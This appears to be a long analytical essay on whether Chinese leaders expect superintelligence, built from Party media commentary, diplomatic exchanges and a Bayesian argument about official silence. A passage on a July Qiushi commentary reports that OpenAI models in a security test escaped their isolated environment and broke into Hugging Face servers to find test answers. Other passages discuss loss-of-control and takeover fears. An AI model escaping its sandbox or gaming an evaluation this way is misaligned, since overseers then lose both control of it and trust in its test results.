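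Zeng called for an international body with the power to act, and said it would be better to slow down slightly than to rush humanity into a danger from which it could never recover (万劫不复). But he and Peng were talking mostly about other countries. Peng said that some developed countries had "the accelerator pressed to the floor", and Zeng replied that countries with advanced technology had a special duty not to develop superintelligence blindly before there were rules. A Chinese official could agree with all of this and still see no reason for Chinese companies to slow down.

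The dialogue is good evidence that editors at the *People's Daily* considered superintelligence a serious subject. It is weaker evidence of the leadership's views, because Zeng was giving his own opinion. *China Daily* added a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

In June Yang Jianlei, a professor of computer science at Beihang University, took nearly the opposite position in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a magazine run by the *Qiushi* publishing house. In the essay, also available on *Qiushi*'s website (求是网), he denies that AI is "digital life" and describes large models as statistical systems made from algorithms, computing power and data. He lists panic about machines replacing people among the misconceptions that could lead to strategic misjudgement.

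Yang thinks AI recognises patterns far better than people can, is starting to be able to make scientific discoveries, and is turning from a passive tool into an active collaborator. But he argues that none of this gives it consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own. Even if he is right, machines without consciousness could still become more capable than people and escape human control.

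Yang's policy advice is better evidence of what he expects. He warns against "large-model worship" (大模型崇拜), wants lighter models for particular industries, and hopes China can escape the Western habit of piling up computing power. Someone who thought that ever larger models would soon produce AGI would be unlikely to recommend this. But Yang also says that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, which would be a reason to use less computing power whatever he expected about AGI.

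Wang Xiaowei, another contributor to the same feature, worries that people who confide in chatbots may lose patience with real relationships, and that people who hand over their writing and programming to AI may lose the ability to think for themselves. The *Qiushi* essay on human control that Arcesati cites raised the same concern on 16 July, the day before Xi's Shanghai speech. So Party writers who call for AI to stay under human control may be as worried about people becoming passive as about AI escaping control.

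State-run academic journals can publish bolder views. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025), Yang Qingfeng, a professor at Fudan University, rejects the common view that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages on one continuous path. He sees a break where AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent, and another where superintelligent agents come to possess knowledge in their own right. The Chinese original appeared in *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学), a scholarly journal that does not set out the Party's line.

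### After the Shanghai speech

Two days after Xi spoke in Shanghai, the "website commentator" of 求是网 published an explanation of his remark that AI should run both fast and steadily. The dangers it lists are biased algorithms, people trapped in information bubbles, misuse of data, and a wider gap between rich and poor. The commentator writes that machines can analyse problems but cannot decide what is fair or take responsibility for anyone. The article does not mention superintelligence or loss of control.

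On 24 July 求是网 ran a much more alarming commentary under the byline Zhong Yan. Its title asks who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Zhong Yan begins with an incident that OpenAI had just disclosed. The company had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could exploit security flaws. It had relaxed some safety restrictions for the test but had not given the models direct internet access. The models broke out of their isolated environment, worked out that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and found a way into its servers. Zhong Yan compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's drawers for answers.

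Zhong Yan then describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Without any malice, it would use up more and more of the Earth's materials, land and energy to make them. Zhong Yan does not mention Yang Jianlei's essay, but the example is a good reply to it, because it shows that a machine with a goal and enough tools to pursue it can be dangerous without having a mind of its own.

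In the commentary, Zhong Yan writes that a growing body of opinion (越来越多的观点认为) holds that loss of control is a real risk and no longer science fiction. Zhong Yan also reports the disagreement. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent. Elon Musk predicted that AI might surpass human intelligence by 2030 and thought that AGI might escape human control. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan sides with those who are worried but does not claim that superintelligence is coming.

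Zhong Yan's conclusion is mostly about policy, and it is convenient for China. Zhong Yan argues that the European Union regulates too strictly for innovation to flourish, and that the United States leaves AI to the market and neglects safety, as the OpenAI incident supposedly proves. Zhong Yan also says that refusing to develop or use AI is "absolutely not" the answer. Even an editor who thought fears of runaway AI were exaggerated would have had a reason to publish the piece, because it embarrassed an American company a week after Xi had presented China as a leader in making global rules.

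The calmer of these two articles has the more authoritative byline, "website commentator", meaning someone who speaks for the site. The other is signed "Zhong Yan", which may be a pen name, and lists no post or institution.

Newspapers that explained the Shanghai speech were closer to the calmer article. Yang Zekun of Renmin University, writing in the *Beijing Daily* on 27 July, listed discrimination, data leaks, deepfakes and misuse as AI's dangers, and insisted that governing AI does not mean holding it back. Guangming's theory website republished the piece.

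In a *People's Daily* article of 20 August, which 求是网 republished, Wei Liang was more impressed by the technology. Wei wrote that models had reached "human-like" or even "superhuman" levels (“类人”甚至“超人”) in some fields, and that agents were moving towards learning and evolving on their own. He added that the length of certain software tasks that the best agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Wei does not extrapolate from this, but at that rate agents that could manage one-hour tasks would manage forty-hour tasks in roughly two to three years. People who expect AGI soon often argue from figures like these. Wei goes on to discuss protein structures, translating glasses and factory robots.

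### The November article

The warning about an intelligence explosion comes from "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance" (如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战), an article in *Qiushi*'s twenty-second issue of 2026, which the journal's website (求是网) posted on 16 November.

The issue led with an article by Xi about the Asia-Pacific, timed for a summit in Shenzhen that week. The article on AI ran under the label "Focus on AI" (关注人工智能). The journal's video guide to the issue, 求是网's *权威导读！2026年第22期《求是》重点文章来了* (2026), presented Xi's article but did not mention the one on AI.

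The standing of the author, Qing Yuan (青原), is harder to determine, because *Qiushi* publishes contributors of very different rank. A September contents page in 求是 (2026) lists Xi's speech first, followed by an explanation from the journal's editorial department and an article by the science minister. Further down are pieces by the journal's own commentator, the central bank governor, a physicist, a provincial Party office and an ordinary Party member who sent in a letter.

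Qing Yuan may be a pen name, because the article gives no post for the writer. Professors and officials who write for Party publications usually give theirs. Party outlets often use pen names for articles written by a department or a group of editors. *People's Daily*, for example, publishes commentaries on foreign affairs under the name Zhong Sheng. If Qing Yuan is also a collective pen name, the article has more institutional weight than a professor's essay, but less than one from the editorial department or the journal's commentator, and far less than one by Xi.

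Most of the article is about international politics. Qing Yuan complains that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital, that talks on global rules take years, and that certain countries use export controls to cut others off. The warning comes at the end of a paragraph on cross-border dangers, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and weapons that might escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan introduces it as "even more alarming" (更令人警惕).

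| Chinese text | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 持续自我进化 | Continual self-evolution (a feature that advanced agents already show) |
| 已有脱离人类约束的迹象 | Already showing signs of breaking free of human constraints (frontier models) |
| 在智能爆发的过程中 | In the course of an intelligence explosion, or burst |
| 与人类预期不一致的目标 | Goals at odds with human expectations |
| 威胁人类生存的重大安全风险 | Major safety risks that threaten human survival |

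Qing Yuan does not use the words "superintelligence" or "AGI", but calls AI a "general-purpose disruptive technology" (通用颠覆性技术) that can improve itself, and later says this makes it unlike any existing technology. This departs from the comparison with electricity, because electricity changed every industry but did not improve itself.

### Explosion or burst?

The Chinese phrase 智能爆发 is less definite than "intelligence explosion". jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take it to mean only a burst of intelligence. The word 爆发 describes volcanoes erupting and epidemics breaking out, while a bomb exploding is 爆炸. On the looser reading, Qing Yuan may mean only the rapid progress everyone can see.

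The rest of the article supports the stronger reading to some extent. Qing Yuan writes about AI that iterates autonomously, agents that evolve by themselves and abilities that keep leaping forward, which are all elements of an intelligence explosion. Chinese companies were also discussing the idea openly. According to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". An editor who followed the industry would probably have known what the phrase suggested. But Qing Yuan never describes AI systems taking over AI research, which is what would make the growth explosive.

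Even if 智能爆发 means a burst rather than an intelligence explosion, Qing Yuan still warns that AI may develop goals people did not intend and may threaten human survival. Qing Yuan writes that these things *may* happen during the 智能爆发, but does not apply the same "may" to the 智能爆发 itself. That could mean the author assumes it will happen, which would be a bold assumption if the term means an intelligence explosion but an unremarkable one if it means a burst.

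### Was it the strongest warning so far?

Sheehan considers the article's warning the strongest in any outlet of such authority. Zeng's dialogue rivals it, because the *People's Daily* also belongs to the Central Committee and the dialogue described an existential risk, a danger from which humanity can never recover. Zeng also went further than the article by asking for a slower pace.

Sheehan's judgement still holds if we consider the byline as well as the outlet. In January the newspaper quoted a scientist already known for such concerns. In November the journal printed the warning in an article with no outside expert's name attached, as part of a general account of the world's problems with AI. The November warning is therefore harder to dismiss as one person's opinion, although this does not establish that the leadership shares it.

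One reply to Sheehan is that readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, not as a change of policy. The article supports this reply. Qing Yuan quotes Xi on AI's opportunities and challenges, and again when introducing the remedies, but does not attribute the warning about survival to him. Party writers have strong reason to cite Xi when they can, so the lack of a citation here suggests that Qing Yuan went beyond anything Xi had said in public.

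Another reply is that Qing Yuan wants governance to speed up, not AI development to slow down. Qing Yuan complains that technology keeps running ahead of governance, and calls for better tools for detecting deepfakes, tracing vulnerabilities and assessing risks. Qing Yuan also wants countries to draw red lines while leaving industry reasonable room to experiment. The article does not propose limits on training or a pause if models begin to improve themselves. But a writer could fear an intelligence explosion and still reject a slowdown, for example because it would keep China behind the United States.

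The proposed timetable is harder to reconcile with such a fear. Because rival blocs cannot agree on much, Qing Yuan suggests starting with subjects that are not politically sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and leaving autonomous weapons to long-term dialogue. This makes sense if AI will take decades to become dangerous, but an intelligence explosion might be over before the blocs had built enough trust. Either the author does not expect one soon or the warning had little influence on the proposals.

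### Belief, preparation or debate?

The article is some evidence that China's leaders regard such a danger as possible, because *Qiushi*'s editors work for the Central Committee and would be unlikely to print a warning about human survival if they knew that Xi considered the idea ridiculous. It is much weaker evidence that the leaders expect it, partly because the warning is also useful to them. Qing Yuan follows the warning by saying that no country can manage such risks alone, then recommends the United Nations and the new organisation for AI cooperation in Shanghai. The journal also published the article three days before Xi met President Trump.

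The article could instead be preparing officials for a new policy. If so, other writers should soon begin repeating its language. On 1 December the *People's Daily* published an essay on safe and controllable AI by Zhang Hongshi, the Party secretary of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, and the *Qiushi* website (求是网) republished it. Zhang quotes Xi's Shanghai speech and mentions systems getting out of control, alongside hallucinations, deepfakes and misuse. He wants audits, monitoring and a human ready to step in when high-risk systems fail, but he does not mention an intelligence explosion or a threat to human survival. His essay gives no sign of a new policy, though he may have written it before Qing Yuan's article appeared, and two weeks is a short time in which to judge.

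Zhang's essay also casts some doubt on a common reading of the phrase "inherent risks" in Xi's speech. Arcesati took it as a possible sign of worry about flaws in the design of models. Zhang gives hallucinations, misuse of data and deepfakes as examples of inherent and application risks, and places harm from out-of-control systems among the secondary risks. If officials understand the phrase as he does, it has less to do with machines pursuing their own goals than it first appears.

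*Qiushi*'s website, 求是网, continued to promote Qing Yuan's article. On 27 November it published the article's list of remedies as a separate column, with a link to the original. The column omits the warning about survival, but this was probably not a retreat, because the warning came from a different part of the article. The column credits Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming, who also edited Zhong Yan's July commentary. Some of the website's attention to the subject could be explained by a few interested editors, without any instruction from above.

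Several publications also seem to print different sides of a debate. Manoj's *Deep dive into Qiushi's latest edition* describes an issue that opened with Xi's January speech on future industries and included a piece on basic research by Zhang Jun, whom Manoj found quite critical. In May, *Qiushi* had published an article by Yu Xiaohui, the president of a research academy under the industry ministry, that opened with Xi's established description of AI as a driver of industrial change. *Qiushi* therefore published both the conventional economic view and Qing Yuan's warning within six months.

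The Central Party School, which trains senior officials, also publishes articles that treat AI as an economic matter. In November Guangming's theory website excerpted one from the school's newspaper, *Study Times* (学习时报), by Pu Songtao of a state research institute for the electronics industry. Pu was commenting on recent State Council instructions about AI and employment. He wants eastern regions to concentrate on AI-native businesses and high-end services, and central and western ones to develop data labelling, smart devices and the running of computing centres. He also hopes that AI will help more people to start their own businesses. He doesn't discuss whether these jobs would last if machines could soon do most intellectual work. This is only weak evidence that he doesn't expect such machines soon, because he was explaining a policy for creating jobs and had little reason to raise the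 question.

Zeng, Yang Jianlei and Qing Yuan could disagree in print about what AI might become because none of them challenged the policy of developing it. A text from a more senior source would be better evidence that the leaders' views had changed. If *Qiushi*'s editorial department used 智能爆发 ("intelligence explosion") in an article, that would suggest the phrase had official backing, and if Xi used it, that would be stronger evidence still.

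## How has Beijing answered American warnings about superintelligence?

Beijing has agreed to discuss AI's dangers with Washington but has refused to slow its own AI development, and its officials have avoided calling the technology "superintelligence" themselves. Their replies are weak evidence of what China's leaders expect, because a government could have given most of them whether it dismissed superintelligence or feared it.

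### Geneva and Lima

The two governments were already talking about AI before superintelligence came up. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("A turning point for China–US AI?"), a programme on state broadcaster CCTV, recounts these talks. Xi and President Biden agreed to a dialogue in 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI's technical risks and global governance. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

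The Lima statement shows that Beijing will accept a specific principle when it applies equally to both sides and requires little sacrifice. It provides almost no evidence of Beijing's views on AGI, because a program without general intelligence could help start a nuclear war by misreading radar signals.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He predicted that unless researchers slowed down, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea of a slowdown (The Straits Times, 2026, *AI Armageddon looks different from China*). But Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead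 in AI would put the world in grave danger, and he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. "Fearmongering" is the closest any of these official replies comes to disbelief. However, Amodei had warned about China as well as AI, and Guo went straight on to mention confrontation and competition, so he may have been objecting mainly to the fear of China.

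Even a leader convinced that superintelligence was near would have had reason to reject Amodei's proposal. It asked China to slow down while the United States kept it short of chips, which would have helped preserve the American lead. The research group Omdia thinks Beijing sees the American calls as an attempt to secure an advantage, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*.

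The request was also easy for Beijing to refuse, because the call for a slowdown came from a company executive, not the American government. The day before Guo spoke, Trump had played down calls for his administration to intervene and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Guo did not publicly offer a Chinese slowdown in return for chips, or demand that the Americans stop first. A Chinese leader who feared that an American laboratory was about to build superintelligence could have done either, so the lack of both counts slightly against such a fear. Officials may have been franker in private. Trade negotiators discussed AI in New York that month, as Edemilson Paraná notes in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*.

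### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the internet regulator's magazine, on 13 September. It appeared only a day after Amodei's essay, so Chen had probably written it before he could have read Amodei's proposal. Foreign reporters still connected it with the argument over a slowdown. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, treated the essay and the foreign ministry's reply as parts of one story.

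In David Cowhig's English translation, Chen begins by calling AI a new arena for rivalry among the major powers. He goes over Xi's familiar statements on AI under eight headings, then lists six risks. The Chinese financial press published extracts that include these risks.

| Risk, in Chen's order | What Chen describes |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to mass-produce rumours and stir up conflict |
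| Cyberattacks | Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much easier to find and exploit software flaws |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies mine Chinese data, users give sensitive information to foreign AI products, and outsiders take over open-source agents |
| Unequal development | Certain countries use export controls and closed systems to hold others back |
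| Social governance | Algorithms are opaque, data is "poisoned", and nobody is clearly responsible for automated decisions |
| War | Better algorithms bring more precise perception, judgement and strikes, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

All six are about people misusing AI, governments competing over it, or institutions relying on flawed systems. None requires AI more capable than today's. Catherine Thorbecke, the columnist in The Straits Times, points out that the essay does not mention human extinction. In her view, Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

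Chen takes the technology seriously. He writes that cyber conflict has entered a stage in which attack and defence are fully automatic and AI fights AI (AI对AI), and he thinks the side with better algorithms will hold the initiative on the battlefield. This is fairly close to the American argument that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a lasting military advantage, but Chen is writing about winning battles and does not suggest that any country's lead would become permanent.

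Chen's job explains much of his list. The Ministry of State Security catches spies and protects the Party from subversion, so its minister would put hostile propaganda and leaked secrets near the top whatever he thought about superintelligence. Other officials had different priorities. Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration set out five risks on 1 September. The keywords attached to 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("Cyberspace Administration: AI currently faces five main kinds of security risk") include agents, permissions and loss of control (失控), so Wang probably raised a danger missing from Chen's six.

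The essay is still better evidence than Guo's reply, because Chen was addressing Chinese officials. If he had expected an American superintelligence within a few years, the sixth risk would have been an obvious place to mention it. That he didn't suggests it was not among his main public concerns. But Chen is a minister outside the Politburo, and he was writing for publication.

The minister called for quickly creating a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He wanted this system to support AI's development, so he saw no contradiction between warning about AI and building more of it.

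### A channel for AI incidents

Xi and Trump met in Washington on 24 September. According to CCTV, they agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told the programme that the two sides had agreed to the channel in principle in May, when Trump visited Beijing, and that he understood it was already running. Chris Lehane of OpenAI compared the channel to the "red telephone", the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis.

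A leader would want such a channel whether he or she feared runaway AI or only ordinary mistakes. The programme gives an example of an ordinary mistake. CNN had reported that an American military AI system wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the system's report and found the error. If the ship had been Chinese, a quick call might have prevented a crisis, whatever either government believed about superintelligence.

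The programme also compares the threat from AI to that from nuclear weapons, and quotes Geoffrey Hinton's argument that rivals can cooperate because no country wants AI to take over. It discusses whether people could keep control of machines that decide and act as well as humans or better. But it presents the fear of an "AI doomsday" (AI末日) mainly as an anxiety in American society, so it is hard to tell whether the producers shared that fear or were reporting on a rival's troubles.

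The Chinese summary of the leaders' conversation is more conventional. As Paraná relays it in *Beijing Review*, Xi and Trump said that the two countries should draw on their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. That phrase refers to what people do with AI, whereas "loss of control", the phrase Xi had used in July, can describe AI itself going wrong.

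### A term that China "respects"

After the summit, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). It also said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If Xi had really agreed to the new name, it would have been a remarkable change in official Chinese language.

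A reporter asked the foreign ministry about it on 26 September. According to CCTV's text of the exchange, the spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the US position and also respects the US wording" (重视美方的立场，也尊重美方的提法). *Tifa* (提法), translated here as "wording", is the Party's term for a fixed phrase. The spokesperson therefore treated "super intelligence" as the Americans' *tifa* and did not adopt it as China's.

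The rest of the reply confirms this. The spokesperson used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence (人工智能) three times but never used the term for superintelligence (超级智能). The reply ends by inviting all sides to "seek consensus" (寻求共识) as the technology develops, which politely contradicts the White House, since the invitation would be odd if the presidents had already reached a consensus.

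Beijing's caution does not show that it rejects the idea of superintelligence, because Trump was renaming existing technology rather than making a forecast. On 29 September he ordered the American government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", explaining that "artificial" made a real technology sound fake. He applies the term "super intelligence" even to today's chatbots. China also had a practical reason to keep the old name, since Xi's speeches, the Five-Year Plan and the AI+ initiative all use it.

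### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not gone into what it meant. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which called for human control only over the use of nuclear weapons.

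Xinhua's Chinese readout is much vaguer. Xi's remarks about AI take up one sentence, which comes after Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. He says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks, and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). The readout does not mention guardrails, a rule for military decisions, or the incident channel.

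In Xinhua's readout, the Chinese term for superintelligence appears only in Trump's remarks, where he proposes more cooperation on "farm products, energy, superintelligence and other fields" (农产品、能源、超级智能等领域). Xi's sentence has the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

The American account may overstate what Xi accepted, or the Chinese one may understate it. The Chinese readout does report one agreement, to draw up an action plan for stable relations, and Beijing could easily have listed the guardrails there too if it had considered them settled. The presidents may have agreed only in general terms, or Beijing may not have wanted to announce a limit on its armed forces. BigGo Finance reports that Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting, which may have made Xi less willing to publicize a joint success.

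Xi had already used the same phrase about human control in Shanghai in July, and Xinhua's commentary on that speech illustrated the phrase with China's cybersecurity law and its rules on deepfakes and generative AI. But in Shenzhen he chose to raise the subject with the president of the only country ahead of China in AI. That is some evidence that he takes the danger seriously, but he could do so without expecting superintelligence.

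### Disbelief, fear or diplomacy?

Leaders who did not believe in superintelligence could have behaved the same way. They would have suspected that the call for a slowdown was a trick, and accepted talks because ordinary AI can also cause accidents. Chen's essay fits this explanation best, since he takes today's models very seriously and sees many dangers in them.

Leaders who believed in superintelligence and feared falling behind might also have refused to slow down. Paraná writes in *Beijing Review* that if each country assumes its own restraint will let the other move ahead, going faster looks rational to both. But the same can happen with any valuable technology, so China's refusal does not show that its leaders have superintelligence in mind.

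Diplomacy explains much of the rest of Beijing's response. Guo spoke ten days before a summit that both governments wanted to go well. Talks on AI present China as America's equal, and none of the commitments in the Chinese accounts would require a Chinese company to change its plans. Beijing could want a successful summit and talks on these terms whatever it believed about superintelligence.

In these public exchanges, Chinese officials never called on the United States to stop building superintelligence, or proposed limits on training or on AI that improves itself. This is the main reason to doubt that Beijing fears an imminent American superintelligence. Leaders with that fear might have kept quiet because they thought Washington would refuse, or because asking would reveal how far behind they felt. But China's leaders had two summits in two months with a president eager to talk about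 superintelligence, and the Chinese accounts of both are about misuse, safety risks and human control.

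## What can leaders' silence about superintelligence prove?

China's leaders have discussed AI's dangers with Washington but have not said in public that they expect superintelligence. Their silence makes it only a little less likely that they do expect it, because leaders who did would have had several reasons not to say so.

The economist Bryan Caplan explained in Econlib's *Silent Signals* (2006) that silence is informative if people who know something usually gain by speaking, and people who don't know it usually gain by staying quiet. A student who leaves an exam question blank probably doesn't know the answer, since writing it down would have earned marks. But a student who doesn't mention Tolstoy in a maths exam may well have heard of him, because mentioning him would have wasted time and earned nothing.

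Caplan also argued that a defendant who refuses to testify is probably guilty. Some of his readers objected that lawyers often advise innocent clients not to testify, because a nervous witness can do badly under cross-examination. A Politburo member is more like the defendant than the student, because he would gain little by publishing a forecast of superintelligence, and a wrong one could embarrass him.

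### A worked example

Suppose an observer initially sees a 20 per cent chance that China's leaders expect superintelligence soon. This number and those that follow are only illustrative. "Silence" here means that the leaders have not clearly said in public that they expect superintelligence soon.

To judge what silence proves, an observer first needs to know how likely it would be if the leaders did expect superintelligence. If, for example, there were an 80 per cent chance that they would mention it at a meeting or in a speech, and editors let half of such remarks through, the public would hear about it 40 per cent of the time. The chance of silence would then be 60 per cent. Editors do make cuts like this. They omitted Xi's warning about technology getting out of control from the January 2026 readout.

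Leaders who did not expect superintelligence would nearly always be silent about it, say with probability 0.95. The other 0.05 allows for statements that they might make for effect, for example to impress foreign guests. The chance that the leaders hold the belief, given their silence, is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.12}{0.88} \approx 0.14$$

In a hypothetical group of 100 governments, 20 expect superintelligence, and 12 of those keep quiet about it. The other 80 don't expect it, and 76 of those keep quiet. Of the 88 silent governments, 12 expect superintelligence, or about 14 per cent. So if we learn that a government is silent, the probability that it expects superintelligence falls from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent.

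The result depends heavily on how likely believers are to stay silent. The table changes only that probability.

| Probability that believers stay silent | Chance that the leaders are believers, given silence |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 3% |

People who disagree about what the silence proves are mostly disagreeing about the left-hand column.

A clear statement would be much stronger evidence than silence. Eight of the 20 believing governments would make one, compared with four of the other 80, so the chance that the leaders were believers would rise to 67 per cent.

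Real remarks are usually more ambiguous. Suppose that after a long silence a leader says something that is 2.5 times as likely to come from a believer as from anyone else. The odds of 12 to 76 become 30 to 76, and the chance of belief rises to about 28 per cent, higher than it was at the start. A ratio of about 2.5 might be right for Xi's 2026 warnings about loss of control. But if concern about ordinary AI agents is enough to explain them, the ratio is close to 1 and the warnings barely change the odds.

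### Counting the same evidence twice

This calculation goes wrong if the observer counts one remark several times. If two newspapers reprint the leader's remark and the observer treats each reprint as new evidence of the same strength, the figure rises from 28 to 71 per cent, even though the observer has learned nothing new about what the leader believes.

This mistake is easy to make in China, where the government writes "scripted" articles that newspapers must reprint with light changes. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of Party newspapers carried some scripted material on 90 per cent of days from 2012 to 2022. *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary of the research by Stanford's SCCEI, reports that the scripted share of front pages rose from 7 to 20 per cent between 2012 and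 2021, and that newspapers increasingly copied the scripts word for word. During sensitive political events, scripts make up more than half of all articles.

If twenty provincial newspapers print the same paragraph about AI, that is evidence of a campaign to spread its message, but not of twenty separate opinions.

Observers can make the same mistake with silence if they count every speech that omits superintelligence as independent evidence. Leaders who have decided not to mention it will leave it out of all their speeches. If observers treated ten such speeches as independent, each as strong as the silence in the example, they would wrongly lower the chance of belief from 20 per cent to less than 0.3 per cent. Another such speech adds much evidence only if something has happened to give the leaders a new reason to mention superintelligence.

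### Why believers might keep quiet

Leaders who thought superintelligence would decide the balance of power might treat that forecast and any plans based on it as state secrets. In that case, the more seriously they took the idea, the less they would say about it in public.

Leaders might also stay silent because they worry about provoking rivals. Beijing has changed its public language for this reason before, with Made in China 2025, its 2015 plan to make Chinese companies leaders in high technology. *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?*, by Eliot Chen, found more than 1,400 articles that mentioned the plan in the *People's Daily* and Xinhua from 2015 to 2017. In March 2018 an American government report that helped start the trade war mentioned the plan 116 times. On 17 May the references in Chinese media almost stopped. A directive leaked in June confirmed that the Party's propaganda department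 had told the media not to mention the plan. Over the following year the two outlets published only about 40 articles that mentioned it.

The policy continued after the name was dropped, so the missing name did not mean that China had given up. In *Evolving Made in China 2025*, a report for the German research institute MERICS, Zenglein and Holzmann call the change of language tactical and say that Beijing's aims remained the same.

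Leaders may also be silent because they fear alarming workers, which is plausible but harder to document. Announcing that machines would soon outthink people would suggest to students that their degrees might be worth little, at a time when the government is expanding universities. Officials can discuss AI's effects on employment, which the Five-Year Plan requires them to monitor. But it is much easier to promise retraining than to predict that few jobs may be left for retrained workers.

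Ideology could also make the subject awkward, though this is probably a weak reason for silence. In Marx's theory human labour is the source of economic value, and the Party claims to represent working people. Machines that worked and thought better than people would raise difficult questions about both. But as materialists, Marxists think that minds arise from matter, so they have no obvious reason to deny that a machine could have one. The *People's Daily* also printed Zeng Yi's description of superintelligence as something like a living being.

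Official phrases also change slowly. Xi has called AI a "strategic technology" since 2018, and any replacement would have to be drafted, approved and explained to officials across the country. His private views could change a good deal in the meantime.

### Why silence still counts for something

Leaders have to tell the bureaucracy at least some of their priorities if they want it to act on them. Caixin Global's *‘Made in China 2025’ Dropped From List of Local Government Priorities* (2018) reports that the State Council has published a list of priorities for local governments since 2016, and that it gives money or favourable policies to those that make progress. Local officials therefore have good reason to work on the priorities Beijing names and neglect others.

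Xi's own words can have a similar effect. Paul Triolo, writing in DigiChina's forum on the April 2025 study session, describes such sessions as a way for Xi to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. In an example from ChinaTalk, the industry ministry quoted Xi's remarks from a study session in the blockchain guidance it issued two years later, in 2021.

Made in China 2025 could continue without its name partly because officials already had their instructions. By the end of 2018, the government had issued 445 documents on how to carry it out, according to Zenglein and Holzmann. Officials have no comparable instructions about superintelligence. If leaders wanted provinces, universities and pension funds to prepare for it, they would have to explain the idea to a great many people, and some of that explanation would probably become public.

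The leaders' silence is therefore fairly good evidence that they have not ordered broad preparations for superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence about what they privately expect, because a leader can expect superintelligence without giving any orders. Chinese companies already say they are pursuing AGI, so such a leader may see no need to tell them to.

### The test of the atomic bomb

China's nuclear weapons programme offers a check from the past, because historians can now compare what the country's leaders said in public with what they said in private. In August 1946, Mao Zedong declared that the atomic bomb was a "paper tiger", meaning that it looked more dangerous than it was. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, a history based on Chinese and Russian archives, explain that he believed people, not weapons, decided wars, and that he did not want Party members to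 be intimidated. But they find that the Party had an early interest in acquiring nuclear weapons. After Mao's statement, the head of its secret service began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists who knew about rockets and nuclear energy.

On 15 January 1955, after hearing reports from two geology officials and a physicist, Mao and other leaders approved a secret nuclear weapons programme. Thirteen days later, Mao told Finland's first ambassador that the United States could not annihilate the Chinese nation with its "small stack of atom bombs". Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog on nuclear policy, reproduces his remarks.

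Three days later, Premier Zhou Enlai told the State Council that China would publicise the peaceful use of atomic energy but keep the work itself secret, according to *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting* (1955). He also announced a national petition against making or using atomic weapons, which villagers could support by a show of hands at mass meetings. The government had decided to make its own atomic weapons only weeks earlier.

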